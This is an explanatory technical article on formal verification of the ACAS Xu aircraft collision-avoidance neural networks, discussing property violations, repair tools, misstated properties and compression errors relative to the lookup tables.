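For any given speeds and intruder heading, the ownship will pass within 500 feet of the intruder only if the bearing falls in a window about one degree wide, which is less than 0.3% of all bearings. At least 2.35% of the region is in violation on N(2,7), so close to nine in ten of the violating inputs must be encounters where the aircraft would miss each other anyway.

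### Newer measurements

The same group later developed a method called ε-ProVe to map where a network satisfies the property (*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023). It samples 3,500 points from a box and labels the box safe if they all satisfy the property, or unsafe if they all violate it. If the sample is mixed, it splits the box and repeats the test on each part, until the boxes reach a minimum size.

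On N(2,1), ε-ProVe took 27 seconds to find 2,462 safe boxes, which together cover 97.47% of the region. This is a deliberate underestimate because it excludes any box that was still mixed at the end. On N(3,3), a single safe box covered the whole region, which agrees with the formal proofs. A box counts as safe if, with 99.9% confidence, at least 99.5% of its points satisfy the property. The 0.5% allowance is quite large when violations may fill less than 1% of the region.

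Marzari and colleagues also tested a million random points on N(2,1), which took 0.6 seconds. Of these points, 99.25% satisfied the property. The standard error is below 0.01 percentage points, so the violation rate is very close to 0.75%. CountingProVe ran for four hours on the same network and only narrowed the rate to between 0.45% and 5.01%. For estimating the rate alone, plain random sampling looks like the better method unless violations are extremely rare.

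All of these figures treat every point in the box as equally likely. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, which concentrates probability around a central point. Its method uses samples to estimate where the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs lies, divides the input space into smaller boxes along that boundary, and runs a verifier on each one. The total probability of the boxes proved safe is a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the property. Subtracting the total probability of the boxes proved unsafe from 1 gives the upper bound. Unlike CountingProVe's bounds, these hold regardless of which samples are drawn.

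The two sets of results overlap on seven networks:

| Network | Violation rate, uniform inputs (CountingProVe) | Violation probability, Gaussian inputs (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| N(2,2) | 1.06% to 4.81% | 0.84% to 7.59% |
| N(2,9) | 0.18% to 2.77% | 0.01% to 4.60% |
| N(3,1) | 1.62% to 4.98% | 2.79% to 7.67% |
| N(3,6) | 1.71% to 4.48% | 1.78% to 8.50% |
| N(3,7) | 0.14% to 2.64% | 0.01% to 7.64% |
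| N(4,1) | 0.33% to 3.04% | below 0.01% to 3.83% |
| N(4,7) | 1.67% to 4.33% | 2.07% to 8.66% |

The columns measure different things, so they need not agree, but in both, the violations are a few per cent or less. Li and colleagues describe the unsafe outcome as COC having the *lowest* score, which is the reverse of property 2, although their numbers make more sense for the real property. They also tested N(5,3) and found no box they could prove unsafe, which fits with its violations being rare.

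### Why is the violation rate not a probability in flight?

Marzari and colleagues point out that the violation rate can be read as the probability of a violation, which is correct if inputs are drawn uniformly at random from the region. Real encounters are not distributed uniformly, and there are several reasons to expect the probability of a violation in them to be very different.

Property 2 applies to only about 0.02% of the input space, because its region covers about 8% of the networks' range of distances, 5% of their ownship speeds and 5% of their intruder speeds. The violations on N(2,7) therefore make up only 5 to 10 millionths of that network's input space. This fraction also treats all inputs as equally likely, so it isn't a probability, but it shows how much the result depends on the range of inputs considered. The fraction may be even lower in real traffic, because few unmanned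 aircraft fly faster than sound.

Bearings are not uniform either, because a fast aircraft mostly meets slow ones ahead of it and soon leaves behind those it has passed. The uniform rate is therefore too low for encounters in this region if the violations are concentrated ahead of the ownship, and too high if they are concentrated behind it.

The previous advisory also matters, because N(2,7) runs only if that advisory was weak left. If the only intruder was more than nine miles away a second earlier, there may have been no reason for the system to advise weak left. The state is easier to reach if a second, closer intruder caused the turn. Sampling uniformly from the box assumes the weak left advisory without accounting for how likely it was.

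Finally, a flight is a sequence of states rather than a set of independent draws. A rate of 2% could mean that nearly every encounter in the region includes a brief violation, or that one encounter in fifty is in violation the whole time. Estimating the probability per encounter requires simulating encounters drawn from a model of actual air traffic, and counting how many include a violation and how many end in a near mid-air collision.

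### Property 2 in later research

Later work on neural networks mostly treats a violation of property 2 as a safety failure. Marzari and colleagues call the violating inputs "unsafe" and the area they fill "dangerous". *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) refers to the "ACAS Xu safety properties" and motivates its work by noting that malfunctions in such systems can threaten lives. This is understandable, since the networks are public, the properties are precisely defined, and property 2 provides over thirty failing networks to practise on.

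The failures are particularly useful for research on *repair*, changing a network until it satisfies a property while preserving the rest of its behaviour. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this goal with a map of N(2,1), in which the ownship flies at 1,185 feet per second and the intruder moves at 7.5, about jogging speed. Red marks the unsafe area, where COC is the worst advisory, and no red remains after the repair.

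Their tool, also called SpecRepair, searches for counterexamples and then continues training the network with an added penalty for each one. If a counterexample survives, the tool doubles its penalty and trains again. When the search finds no more counterexamples, a verifier checks the result. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with three other tools on 33 networks that violate property 2, with a limit of three hours per network:

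| Tool | Networks repaired, out of 33 | Median agreement with the original network |
|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – |

None of the four managed to repair property 7 on N(1,9) or property 8 on N(2,9).

Agreement here means the share of randomly sampled inputs for which the repaired network gives the same advisory as the original. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues did not have the original training data, so they could not compare the repaired networks with the table. If the samples cover the whole input space, a typical nRepair result changes the advisory on about 12% of inputs to remove violations from a region containing 0.02% of them. Since the designers were happy with the original behaviour, this looks like a bad trade. SpecRepair changes far less, but even 0.5% of the input space is many times larger than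 the whole region of property 2.

It is also doubtful whether these repairs would stop the unnecessary turns. SpecRepair's penalty for a counterexample depends on how far the COC score exceeds the highest of the other four, and it falls to zero once COC is no longer the worst. Training can therefore turn case C into case B, with weak left still the best advisory. The repaired network would then satisfy property 2 but still turn the aircraft away from an intruder nine miles off.

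Boetius and colleagues asked whether repair works better with the worst counterexample or with any counterexample. In theory the worst one is preferable, because they showed that repair with arbitrary counterexamples may never finish. On the ACAS Xu networks, however, repair was consistently faster with a verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds. This result is useful to anyone building a repair tool, and it would be equally useful if property 2 had nothing to do with safety. The same is true of most research that uses these failures as test cases. The designers' verdict matters more when someone cites the number of failing networks as evidence that ACAS Xu is dangerous, since 34 of the 36 failures on the originally assigned networks involve property 2.

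## When is the property itself too strict?

Property 2 accounts for most of the failures and has little to do with collisions. The same is true of most of the other properties. Katz and colleagues do not match each property to one of their three stated aims, and none of those aims is that the system must act when a collision threatens, although properties 3 and 4 clearly serve that purpose. Sorted by what their conditions require, the ten look like this:

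| What the property protects | Properties | Failures on the networks originally assigned |
|---|---|---|
| No needless turns for a distant intruder | 1, 2, 6, 10 | 34, all of property 2 |
| No strong turn when there is plenty of time | 7 | 1 |
| Steady advice after a weak left | 8 | 1 |
| A strong turn away from a nearby intruder | 5, 9 | 0 |
| No COC when a collision threatens | 3, 4 | 0 |

Only the last two rows concern collisions directly, and those four properties hold wherever Katz and colleagues meant them to.

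Even these four vary in how much they could prevent. Property 3 applies too late to help, since the aircraft pass each other in under a second. Property 5 applies even later, when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and tau is 0, so by definition the near mid-air collision has already happened. The aircraft are flying in opposite directions on tracks roughly 50 to 155 feet apart, and a strong right turn adds at most about 40 feet to that distance.

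Property 4 is more useful because, in much of the region it covers, the choice between COC and a turn could decide whether there is a near mid-air collision. The ownship is catching up with the intruder at 200 to 500 feet per second and will reach it in 3 to 9 seconds, while a strong turn takes a little over 4 seconds to move the ownship 500 feet sideways.

Property 9 also covers situations where there is time to act. Two slow aircraft will pass each other in 6 to 69 seconds, on tracks 280 to 2,700 feet apart. The property requires a strong left advisory after a weak right throughout this region, even where the aircraft would miss each other by half a mile. This is quite strict, because the table penalises reversals, but N(3,3) satisfies the property.

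### When does a large tau make a turn unnecessary?

Katz and colleagues left N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9) out of properties 3 and 4 without giving a reason. Boniol and colleagues also say that the choice of networks for the ten properties lacks a clear explanation.

The likely reason is that COC is the right answer on these three networks, where tau is at least 60 seconds. If both aircraft fly straight and the intruder is directly in line, the horizontal distance between them when tau runs out is:

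closing speed × tau − starting range

For property 4, the slowest closing speed is 200 feet per second and the longest range is 1,800 feet. With a tau of 60 seconds, by the time the aircraft are at the same height, the ownship has overtaken the intruder and is at least 200 × 60 − 1,800 = 10,200 feet (almost two miles) ahead. For property 3, the same calculation gives at least 114,600 feet, or about 19 nautical miles.

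However, this argument also applies to many networks that Katz and colleagues did not exempt. The aircraft are already at least 7,900 feet apart with a tau of 5 seconds for property 3, and at least 2,200 feet apart with a tau of 20 seconds for property 4. By this reasoning, COC would be safe on 32 of the 42 networks assigned to property 3 and 22 of the 42 assigned to property 4, but none of these networks advises COC in those situations.

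The table's extra penalty on COC after a turn may explain part of this, because throughout both regions the aircraft are on course to pass close enough to trigger it. So at a tau of 60 or more, we would expect the networks to keep turning if the last advisory was a turn, and to stay at COC if it was COC. This matches the exemption exactly. It also means checking properties 3 and 4 on the 12 networks with a previous turn and a tau of at least 60 mostly tests whether the penalty is working.

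The penalty can't explain why N(1,3) to N(1,6) don't advise COC in property 3's region, since their previous advisory was COC. One possible reason is caution, because tau is a prediction, and an intruder that changes its rate of climb can make it wrong within seconds.

A conflict is still possible when tau is large, but there is time to avoid it. For example, an intruder 60,000 feet ahead and closing at 1,000 feet per second arrives after 60 seconds, just as a tau of 60 seconds runs out. Even at 100 feet per second, the slowest ownship speed in property 7, a weak turn takes the ownship 500 feet off its original track in about 20 seconds. Property 7 concerns a tau of 100 seconds, so I see no good case for calling its ban on strong turns too strict. Its failure on N(1,9) is still more likely to be a nuisance than a danger, because there is ample time to correct a bad turn.

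### What happens when the exemptions disappear?

Property 2 originally left out all nine networks whose previous advisory was COC, again without a stated reason. This exemption is harder to understand, because ranking COC last for an intruder nine miles away makes even less sense when the ownship was flying straight than when it was already turning. Perhaps Katz and colleagues expected the property to hold on these networks and saw no need to check.

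The annual verification competition tests the properties on the exempted networks too. Property 2 fails on five of its nine exempted networks, N(1,2) to N(1,6), and properties 3 and 4 fail on all three of theirs.

The six failures of properties 3 and 4 are probably correct behaviour that the competition records as violations. Five of the 39 failures of property 2 are harder to defend, though they are no more dangerous than the other 34. These three properties account for 45 of the competition's 47 failures, and the other two are failures of properties 7 and 8.

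Counting correct behaviour as a violation could do harm if somebody tries to repair the network. A repair tool that made N(1,7) satisfy property 3 would train it to turn for an intruder that is about to pass safely above or below.

### Misstated properties

Some apparent violations may come from copying a property incorrectly. For example, the paper by Li and colleagues reverses property 2, so that it forbids COC as the *best* action. A network would then count as unsafe whenever it correctly gave no alert for an intruder nine miles away.

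Their results suggest that this is an error in the text, not in the experiment. They find that the output of N(1,6) is safe with a probability of at least 98.5%. If they had tested the condition as written, this would mean that N(1,6) advises a turn for nearly every distant intruder, even though its previous advisory was COC. The original condition fits this result much better. Using ProbStar, an older tool, for comparison, they estimate that the probability of a violation on N(1,6) is between 0.3% and 6.6%, which agrees with the competition's verdict that the network violates property 2.

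This mistake is easy to make because some papers on these networks flip the sign of the scores. The competition's files also describe the counterexample rather than the requirement, so anyone who reads one as a list of things the network *should* do will get the property backwards.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues published an erratum to their 2019 paper, *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, correcting the definitions of all three ACAS Xu properties they checked. Their corrected "Property 3" uses the input region of properties 1 and 2 but requires COC to be the best advisory, and is unrelated to property 3 in the standard list.

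The literature therefore has three different conditions for the same region. The table applies them to the made-up cases from the discussion of property 2, where COC was best in case A, second best in case B and worst in case C.

| Source | Condition on COC | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | not the worst | holds | holds | fails |
| Li and colleagues, as written | not the best | fails | holds | holds |
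| Gopinath and colleagues | the best | holds | fails | fails |

Gopinath and colleagues proved that the strictest version holds for N(1,1), where the previous advisory was COC and tau is 0. But on a network whose previous advisory was a turn, this version would also count case B as a violation, even though the designers' bias towards repetition is meant to produce that behaviour.

A similar doubt applies to the tests on the certified tables. Boniol and colleagues store only the winning advisory for each state, which is not enough to check whether the COC score exceeds 1,500 or is the highest of the five. They must have replaced properties 1 and 2, but they do not say with what. The two properties get identical verdicts on every table, as we would expect if the same condition replaced both.

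### Can a network supply its own properties?

If people struggle to write good properties, one alternative is to extract candidates from a network and ask experts whether they make sense. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on N(1,1):

1. They ran 384,221 inputs with known advisories through the network and recorded which ReLUs in each layer were on (passing a positive value) or off.
2. A decision tree looked for patterns of on and off that always went with the same advisory. It found 25.
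3. Reluplex tried to prove that every input producing a given pattern receives that advisory.
4. For patterns that correspond to a simple region of the input space, a solver fitted a box inside the region, so that a person could read it as a list of ranges.

One pattern for COC covered 109,417 of the inputs, more than a quarter of the total. Reluplex proved a narrower version of it within five minutes.

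The experts approved several of the resulting rules, including one they called valid and new. It applies when the intruder is 48,608 feet away, directly behind the ownship, and flying about 18 degrees off the direction opposite to the ownship's. The advisory is then COC, whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. This is clearly right, since the aircraft are flying away from each other.

The rule fixes three of the five inputs at single values, so it covers only a small part of the possible encounters. The other published examples also fix at least one input. Some of the rules may be unproved, because Gopinath and colleagues also produced boxes for patterns that Reluplex could not settle in 12 hours. One rule, which advises a strong left for an intruder 499 feet away, is printed with its bearing limits reversed. No angle is both above −0.314 and below −3.14, so every network satisfies the rule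 as printed.

A more basic problem is that a rule extracted from a network describes what the network already does, so that network can't violate it. The rule becomes a requirement only when an expert endorses it, and the expert may approve a plausible rule without asking what the network should do in cases the rule doesn't cover. I think the method is more useful for finding rules to test on other networks or on the lookup table.

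In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) turned the method into an automated tool. It can now use thresholds on each node's value as well as whether the node is on or off, and it calls a newer verifier. Their motivation is that neural networks learn from examples, often without high-level requirements, whereas engineers usually design safety-critical software from requirements. They demonstrate the tool mainly on image models and report no new expert-approved rules for ACAS Xu.

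### Conditions that do not fit in a box

The ten properties describe encounters using a separate range for each input. This makes even a simple condition like "the intruder is slower than the ownship" awkward to express, because the limit on one speed depends on the other.

If both speeds run from 0 to 1,200 feet per second, the largest box in which the intruder is never faster than the ownship has the ownship above 600 and the intruder below 600. This box covers only half of the combinations we want. A staircase of nine boxes would cover 90%, and no finite number would cover everything. A bigger box would include faster intruders, so the property might fail for encounters it was never meant to cover.

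Boniol and colleagues use this kind of condition in a new property, which they call Property 11:

- the intruder is no faster than the ownship
- range between 8,500 and 62,000 feet
- the intruder is almost exactly behind the ownship
- the two headings differ by at most 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees

The required advisory is COC. The researchers convert each certified table into a binary decision diagram, a graph that determines the advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. They then combine each diagram with a similar one for the property and find no state that satisfies the property's conditions but receives a turn advisory, so the property holds on all five tables.

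Property 11 has a sounder basis than most of the original ten, because it follows from how aircraft move. An intruder that is behind and no faster cannot catch up. (In the written description, the intruder is "approaching the ownship from behind at a lower speed", which is impossible if both fly straight in the same direction.) But the property is still narrow, and Boniol and colleagues do not explain the minimum range of 8,500 feet. If the intruder cannot catch up, COC should also be fine at much shorter ranges. Perhaps they wanted a safety margin, or the tables advise turns at those ranges.

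Boniol and colleagues present such relational properties as an advantage of decision diagrams over neural network verifiers, which typically work with boxes. However, comparing two speeds is a linear constraint, and Reluplex already accepted linear constraints in 2017. The competition's old file format did not support them, but Ladner and colleagues report that the version released in 2026 does. Researchers could therefore now check Property 11 on the prototype networks too.

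### Does the table or the requirement define correct behaviour?

When a table violates a property, either the table or the property has to be revised. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the "ground truth" lies in the table or in higher-level operational requirements, and leave the question open.

One argument for trusting the table over a property is that dynamic programming evaluates each advisory by the states that might follow, while a property only constrains the advisory at a single moment. A sensible-sounding rule can easily forbid something the optimisation chose for a good reason, such as giving no alert in the last five seconds, as the simplified table does. The approach has also been tested. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work ran the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but they offer no comparable evidence that satisfying their ten properties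 makes collisions rarer.

However, the table is optimal only for the penalties and the model of aircraft motion that its designers chose. If they set the penalty on COC too high, the table will be full of needless turns. Comparing the table with itself would never reveal this, but a written requirement might. A pilot or regulator can also read and dispute one sentence much more easily than hundreds of millions of scores.

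I think the right standard depends on what we want to know. The table is what to check against if we're asking whether compression went wrong, because the networks were built to imitate it. To decide whether the system is fit to fly, we need requirements from outside the table, because we can't use the table to check its own scores.

Some of the ten properties are better justified than others. Property 6 has a clear physical justification. Its aircraft have either already passed each other or will pass at least 7,700 feet apart, so there is no reason to turn. If a table violated it, I would suspect an error in the table. Property 2 has no such justification for treating a violation as dangerous, and its designers accepted the failures once they saw them. The exemptions from properties 3 and 4 are also worrying, because they begin at the tau where the networks start to choose COC rather than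 where the geometry first makes COC safe. If Katz and colleagues chose that tau after looking at the table or the networks, those properties partly describe the system they are supposed to test.

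## Which violations come from compressing the table into networks?

Of the 36 failures on the originally assigned networks, the designers have traced only the failure of property 8 on N(2,9) to compression. The failure of property 7 on N(1,9) probably has the same cause, but nobody seems to have published a comparison with the table.

### Property 8 on N(2,9)

ACAS Xu uses N(2,9) when the last advisory was weak left and tau is 100 seconds. Property 8 covers intruders flying in nearly the same direction as the ownship, positioned anywhere from directly behind it to 45 degrees round to the right. Both aircraft travel at 600 to 1,200 feet per second. The property requires the network to either continue the weak left or return to COC.

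Katz and colleagues attributed their counterexample to a disagreement between the network and the lookup table. They had already seen this disagreement in simulations and planned to retrain the network. They don't give the input or the advisory the network chose, so the evidence is a short statement, though they had access to the table.

A disagreement between the network and the table doesn't by itself prove a compression error, because the network might have advised a strong right where the table advised a weak right, and then both would violate the property. But Katz and colleagues clearly treat the disagreement as the network's mistake, and Boniol and colleagues found that the certified table for a previous weak left satisfies property 8. That table is a later version, but the finding still makes a compression error by far the most likely explanation.

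The violations are also very rare. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) examines ten flat slices through the region, all of which contain violations. In a random sample of apparently more than 150,000 points from these slices, only 3 broke the property. That is about 0.002%, far too few to show up in an average accuracy figure.

### Did anyone retrain it?

The later literature shows no sign of a retrained N(2,9). The 2026 competition still includes a network that fails property 8, nine years after Katz and colleagues announced the fix.

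Retraining would have been quick. Julian and colleagues needed about two hours for each small network, and four graphics processors could train all 45 in a day. They describe several improved sets of networks, and one might well satisfy property 8, but they mention formal verification only as future work. Their small networks have 45 nodes in each hidden layer and the verified networks have 50, so the two sets must come from different training runs.

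Julian and Kochenderfer later released a simpler family called HorizontalCAS, which many researchers now use because it is public. It isn't a replacement either, because its networks take only three inputs and don't cover the speeds in property 8. The ownship's speed is fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185.

Outsiders have tried to repair N(2,9) themselves. The method in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* works on the ten slices as follows:

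1. Divide each slice into pieces on which the network is linear.
2. List the corners of every piece. If the property holds at the corners of a linear piece, it holds everywhere inside.
3. Find the smallest change to the last layer's weights that makes every corner satisfy the property.

This took 21 seconds and fixed all ten slices, along with 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples from elsewhere in the region. It didn't break any of 5,466 points that were previously correct, whereas ordinary further training on sampled points broke 650 of them.

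However, the repair did not use the table. At each corner, the target was whichever of weak left and COC the network already scored better, so the repaired network might advise weak left where the table gives COC, which would not violate property 8. The other 290 counterexamples also remained, so the repaired N(2,9) still violates the property.

### Property 7 on N(1,9)

N(1,9) is the network used when the previous advisory was COC and tau is 100 seconds, and property 7 requires that it never advise a strong turn. Reluplex timed out on this query, but a year later *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) reported that ReluVal finished it in about two and a half hours. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) includes the failure of property 7 in a list of 36 repair tasks, along with the failure of property 8 and 34 failures of property 2.

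The evidence that this is a compression error is circumstantial. The certified table for a previous advisory of COC satisfies property 7. Julian and colleagues observe that the region of strong alerts shrinks as tau increases, so we would expect the prototype table to have few or no strong turns at the largest tau. The violations also seem to be rare, which is more typical of an error in fitting the networks than of a policy computed by dynamic programming.

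If the prototype table does satisfy property 7, the error is unusual. The property covers the whole input space of N(1,9), so the table would contain no strong turns for this tau and previous advisory. The network must then have added a strong-turn region, rather than slightly misplaced the edge of one in the table.

Anyone could run a partial test without the table by feeding the counterexample to N(1,8), the network for a tau of 80 seconds. The designers trained each network separately, so a training error in one is unlikely to recur for the same input in the other. If N(1,8) outputs COC or a weak turn, a compression error becomes more likely. If it also outputs a strong turn, the table becomes the most likely source of the violation.

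### How does compression create errors?

Training compares the network with the table only at grid points, so it does not check the network's output between them. The certified tables have 39 values for the bearing, so neighbouring values are more than nine degrees apart on average. For an intruder 60,000 feet away, that is a gap of nearly 10,000 feet.

Suppose the range is the only input. At 10,000 feet, the table scores weak left at 4 and COC at 5, so it advises weak left, the lower score. At 12,000 feet, weak left has risen to 6 and COC is still 5, so it advises COC. Between these grid points, the table uses the nearer one, so its advisory switches at 11,000 feet. Now suppose a network matches the COC score but draws a straight line between the two weak-left scores, 0.3 too low everywhere. Its weak-left scores at the grid points are 3.7 and 5.7, so it gives the right advisory at both,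 and a test at only those points would find no disagreement. But its weak-left score doesn't reach 5 until 11,300 feet, so between 11,000 and 11,300 feet the network advises weak left while the table advises COC.

Larger errors change the advisory at the grid points too, especially where two scores are nearly equal. Julian and colleagues' single large network had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.923 in its scores, so it could easily swap two advisories whose scores differ by less than about 1. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) takes the table's advisory, weak left, as correct for two sets of misclassified points, and corrects them by changing the last layer's weights by only about 0.0001 and 0.001. Such small changes suggest that some of the competing scores are very close.

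Julian and colleagues designed their loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, with this problem in mind. Ordinary squared error penalises scores that are too high and scores that are too low equally. Their version increases the penalty for errors that could change the advisory. If scores are costs, these are scores that are too high for the best advisory or too low for any other. The extra factor is four times as large for the best advisory as for each of the others, because there are four others.

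Suppose the factors are 8 and 2, and consider two networks with errors of the same size:

| | COC score | Weak left score | Advisory | Squared error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10 | 11 | COC | – | – |
| Network A | 10.8 | 10.6 | weak left | 0.80 | 5.44 |
| Network B | 9.2 | 11.4 | COC | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both of A's errors make the right answer look worse, so its weighted error is 8 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.16 = 5.44. B's errors make the right answer look even better, so they incur no extra penalty.

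The large network reproduced 72 to 74% of the table's turn advisories when trained with ordinary squared error, and 90 to 94% with the weighted version. Over all states, including the many where the table's advisory is COC, the network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.02%. But the loss is still an average over millions of states, so a small region of bad advice adds almost nothing to it.

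As a side effect, the weighting also widened the gap between the best advisory and the rest, so the penalties that the system adds in flight had less influence on the networks than on the table. For their final version, Julian and colleagues therefore added those penalties to the table before deciding which advisory to treat as best in training. A network trained this way may differ from the raw table by design, and those differences would be counted as errors in a comparison with the raw table.

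The extra penalty on COC after a turn is also hard to compress, because it stops abruptly at the edge of the area where it applies. Far from the intruder, the cost of COC jumps from about 0 to 15 or more between neighbouring states. A small continuous network can't easily reproduce such a jump, and Julian and colleagues found large errors around the edge, particularly at long range.

Property 2 applies at long range after a turn, so some of its failures may be compression errors near this jump in the scores. The fix was to leave the penalty out of the training data and add it to the network's output afterwards. It isn't clear whether the verified networks were produced this way. If they were, their raw scores would not include the penalty, so it could not explain the failures of property 2.

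### How to diagnose a counterexample

It makes sense to replay the counterexample first, since there may be nothing to diagnose. The ReluVal paper leaves out N(4,2) and N(5,3) when testing property 2, because Reluplex had reported false counterexamples on both due to rounding. This probably explains why Katz and colleagues counted 35 failures instead of 34, as N(4,2) does satisfy the property. (N(5,3) really does violate it, but evidently not at the input that Reluplex found.)

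If the counterexample is genuine and the table is available, the comparison goes like this:

1. Select the part of the table with the same tau and previous advisory as the network.
2. Find the grid values on either side of the counterexample for each of the five inputs. They form a box with 2⁵ = 32 corners, and the table would use the nearest one.
3. Look up the table's advisory at each corner, and the gap between its best and second-best scores.
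4. Run the network at the same corners and compare.
5. Move away from the counterexample along each input until the network obeys the property again, to see how far the bad region extends.

The results can then be read roughly as follows:

| Table at the surrounding corners | Network at the same corners | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the property at the nearest corner | agrees with the table | inherited violation |
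| Obeys the property at the nearest corner, but the advisory changes nearby or the scores are close | mostly agrees | shifted boundary |
| Obeys the property everywhere by a wide margin | agrees | isolated error between grid points |
| Obeys the property everywhere by a wide margin | disagrees | isolated error that training failed to remove |

The repair differs between the last two rows. If the network is wrong at the corners, a bigger network or longer training on the same table may help. If it is right at all 32 corners but wrong in the middle, the designers would have to add training points between the corners, because the table has no data there.

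ReluVal can do step 5 systematically by cutting the input range into small intervals and checking each one. In one test, N(4,1) was supposed to advise a strong right for every range between 400 and 10,000 feet, with the other four inputs fixed. ReluVal found no violations below 6,402 feet and about 98,000 violating intervals above it. These intervals cover nearly all of the range above 6,402 feet, so the network has a single boundary there and no scattered errors. We would need the table to tell whether that boundary is in the right place. The test also sets both speeds to 10 feet per second, much slower than the slowest ownship in the ten standard properties, so the network may never have been trained on similar inputs.

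Outsiders can't carry out the full procedure on the verified networks because the table behind them isn't public. When Boetius and colleagues repaired property 2, they had to use the original network's scores in place of the training data. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) notes that the spacing of the grid's speed values isn't available either.

### What did the experts say about other errors?

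A separate search for errors did involve the networks' developers. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) looked for groups of similar encounters that should all receive the same advisory, then checked whether one of the 45 networks gave the same advisory throughout each group. They clustered 2,662,704 inputs with known advisories by distance, and kept splitting any cluster that contained more than one advisory until every cluster had only one. This produced 7,100 clusters with at least two inputs.

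They ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours each:

| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proved consistent | 18 |
| Proved for some wrong advisories, timed out on the rest | 9 |
| Timed out on everything | 3 |
| Inconsistent advisory found | 6 |

(The paper does not account for the other four.)

The developers then required a counterexample to have the same relative heading and the same two speeds as nearby inputs that the network gets right, so that only the range and bearing differ. Only four of the six clusters had counterexamples of this kind. The developers confirmed that these were valid errors, but described them as small-range or border cases that were not interesting or crucial enough to worry about. They considered the system fairly robust.

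This verdict is reassuring about those four clusters, but some of the errors don't sound minor. In two of the published examples the network advises a strong left instead of a strong right, and in another it does the opposite. These errors may be harmless, because when two aircraft meet nearly head-on, turning left and turning right can be almost equally good, and the advice has to switch from one to the other somewhere. But the paper does not give the table's scores at these points, so we can't tell whether the two turns were nearly tied.

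The search also covered only 40 clusters, about 0.6% of the total. These were the densest clusters, which tend to lie well inside a region with a single advisory, where errors are least likely. The clusters are spheres, but Reluplex can't handle straight-line distance, so Gopinath and colleagues checked only a diamond-like shape inside each one. In five dimensions, this shape fills about 5% of the sphere's volume.

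The reference answers are also in some doubt. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, explain that the known advisories came from running the network itself on grid values supplied by the experts, and that someone then verified the outputs. They don't say whether this meant comparing all 2.7 million outputs with the table. If it did, the four errors are compression errors between grid points. If the check was looser, the errors show only that the network is inconsistent with itself. The later paper also raises the number of proved regions to 177, of which 125 are safe against every wrong advisory and 52 only against particular ones.

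The developers were answering two questions, whether the network was wrong and whether it mattered. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), study only the first, using image classifiers. A verifier might report that a slightly altered 0 is now classified as a 6, but if the altered image looks like a 6, an expert wouldn't call this a bug. They checked counterexamples by hand and found that 79 of 695 (about 11%) were false alarms of this kind for one network that reads handwritten digits, and 35 of 615 (about 6%) for one that classifies photographs of objects. The paper gives 12.86% for the digit network, which does not match its own counts.

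Their solution is to let the expert accept more than one label for an ambiguous image. A similar approach would suit ACAS Xu, with the table in place of the expert. One could accept any advisory whose score in the table is within some tolerance of the best, and count anything worse as an error. Choosing a strong left instead of a strong right would then be acceptable when their scores are nearly tied, but a serious error otherwise.

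### How well do the networks match the certified tables?

Boniol and colleagues compared five networks with the certified tables point by point. They used the first network for each previous advisory, which is the one for a tau of 0.

| Network | Agreement where the table says COC | Agreement where the table says turn |
|---|---|---|
| N(1,1) | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| N(2,1) | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| N(3,1) | 92.30% | 68.53% |
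| N(4,1) | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| N(5,1) | 98.22% | 59.87% |

Boniol and colleagues conclude that the networks are weakest where correct behaviour matters most for safety. If the networks had learned from these tables, the result would be damning, because the networks would be getting 30 to 43% of turn advisories wrong.

But they are not the same tables. The certified ones have ten values of tau where the networks have nine, and they appear to come from the December 2020 standard, which is more than three years younger than the networks. The size of the grid settles the matter. The 2,662,704 inputs in DeepSafe are every combination of the grid values that the developers supplied for one network. Multiplied by 45 networks, this gives 119.8 million, which matches the 120 million states that Julian and colleagues report for the prototype table. For one tau and one previous advisory, the certified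 tables have:

41 ranges × 39 bearings × 39 relative headings × 12 ownship speeds × 12 intruder speeds = 8,979,984 states

That is more than three times as many. The certified grid also isn't just the old one with extra speeds or ranges, because a grid with 39 bearings must have a total divisible by 39, and 2,662,704 is not.

Two tables with different grids could still give the same advice, because both could be samples of the same underlying solution. But the advice did change at least once. Julian and colleagues updated the table partway through their work because the old one too often interrupted a turn with COC and then resumed the turn. In their simulations, the chance of an alert was 55% with the old table and 67% with the new one, although the set of encounters also differed. The table had probably changed in other ways by 2020.

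So part of the gap comes from the difference in versions, and nobody has measured how much. Julian and colleagues achieved 90 to 94% on turns, which suggests that the version difference could explain most of the gap. But that figure is for the single large network on its own table, and the small networks may be less accurate. Both comparisons found that the networks are worse at turns than at COC, so that pattern is probably real even if the 57% doesn't fairly measure the effect of compression.

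The percentages also count all disagreements equally. A strong left in place of a weak left counts the same as COC in place of a strong left, though the second is far more dangerous. Boniol and colleagues don't break the disagreements down by type or say whether they used only states with a tau of 0, the only ones these five networks are meant to handle.

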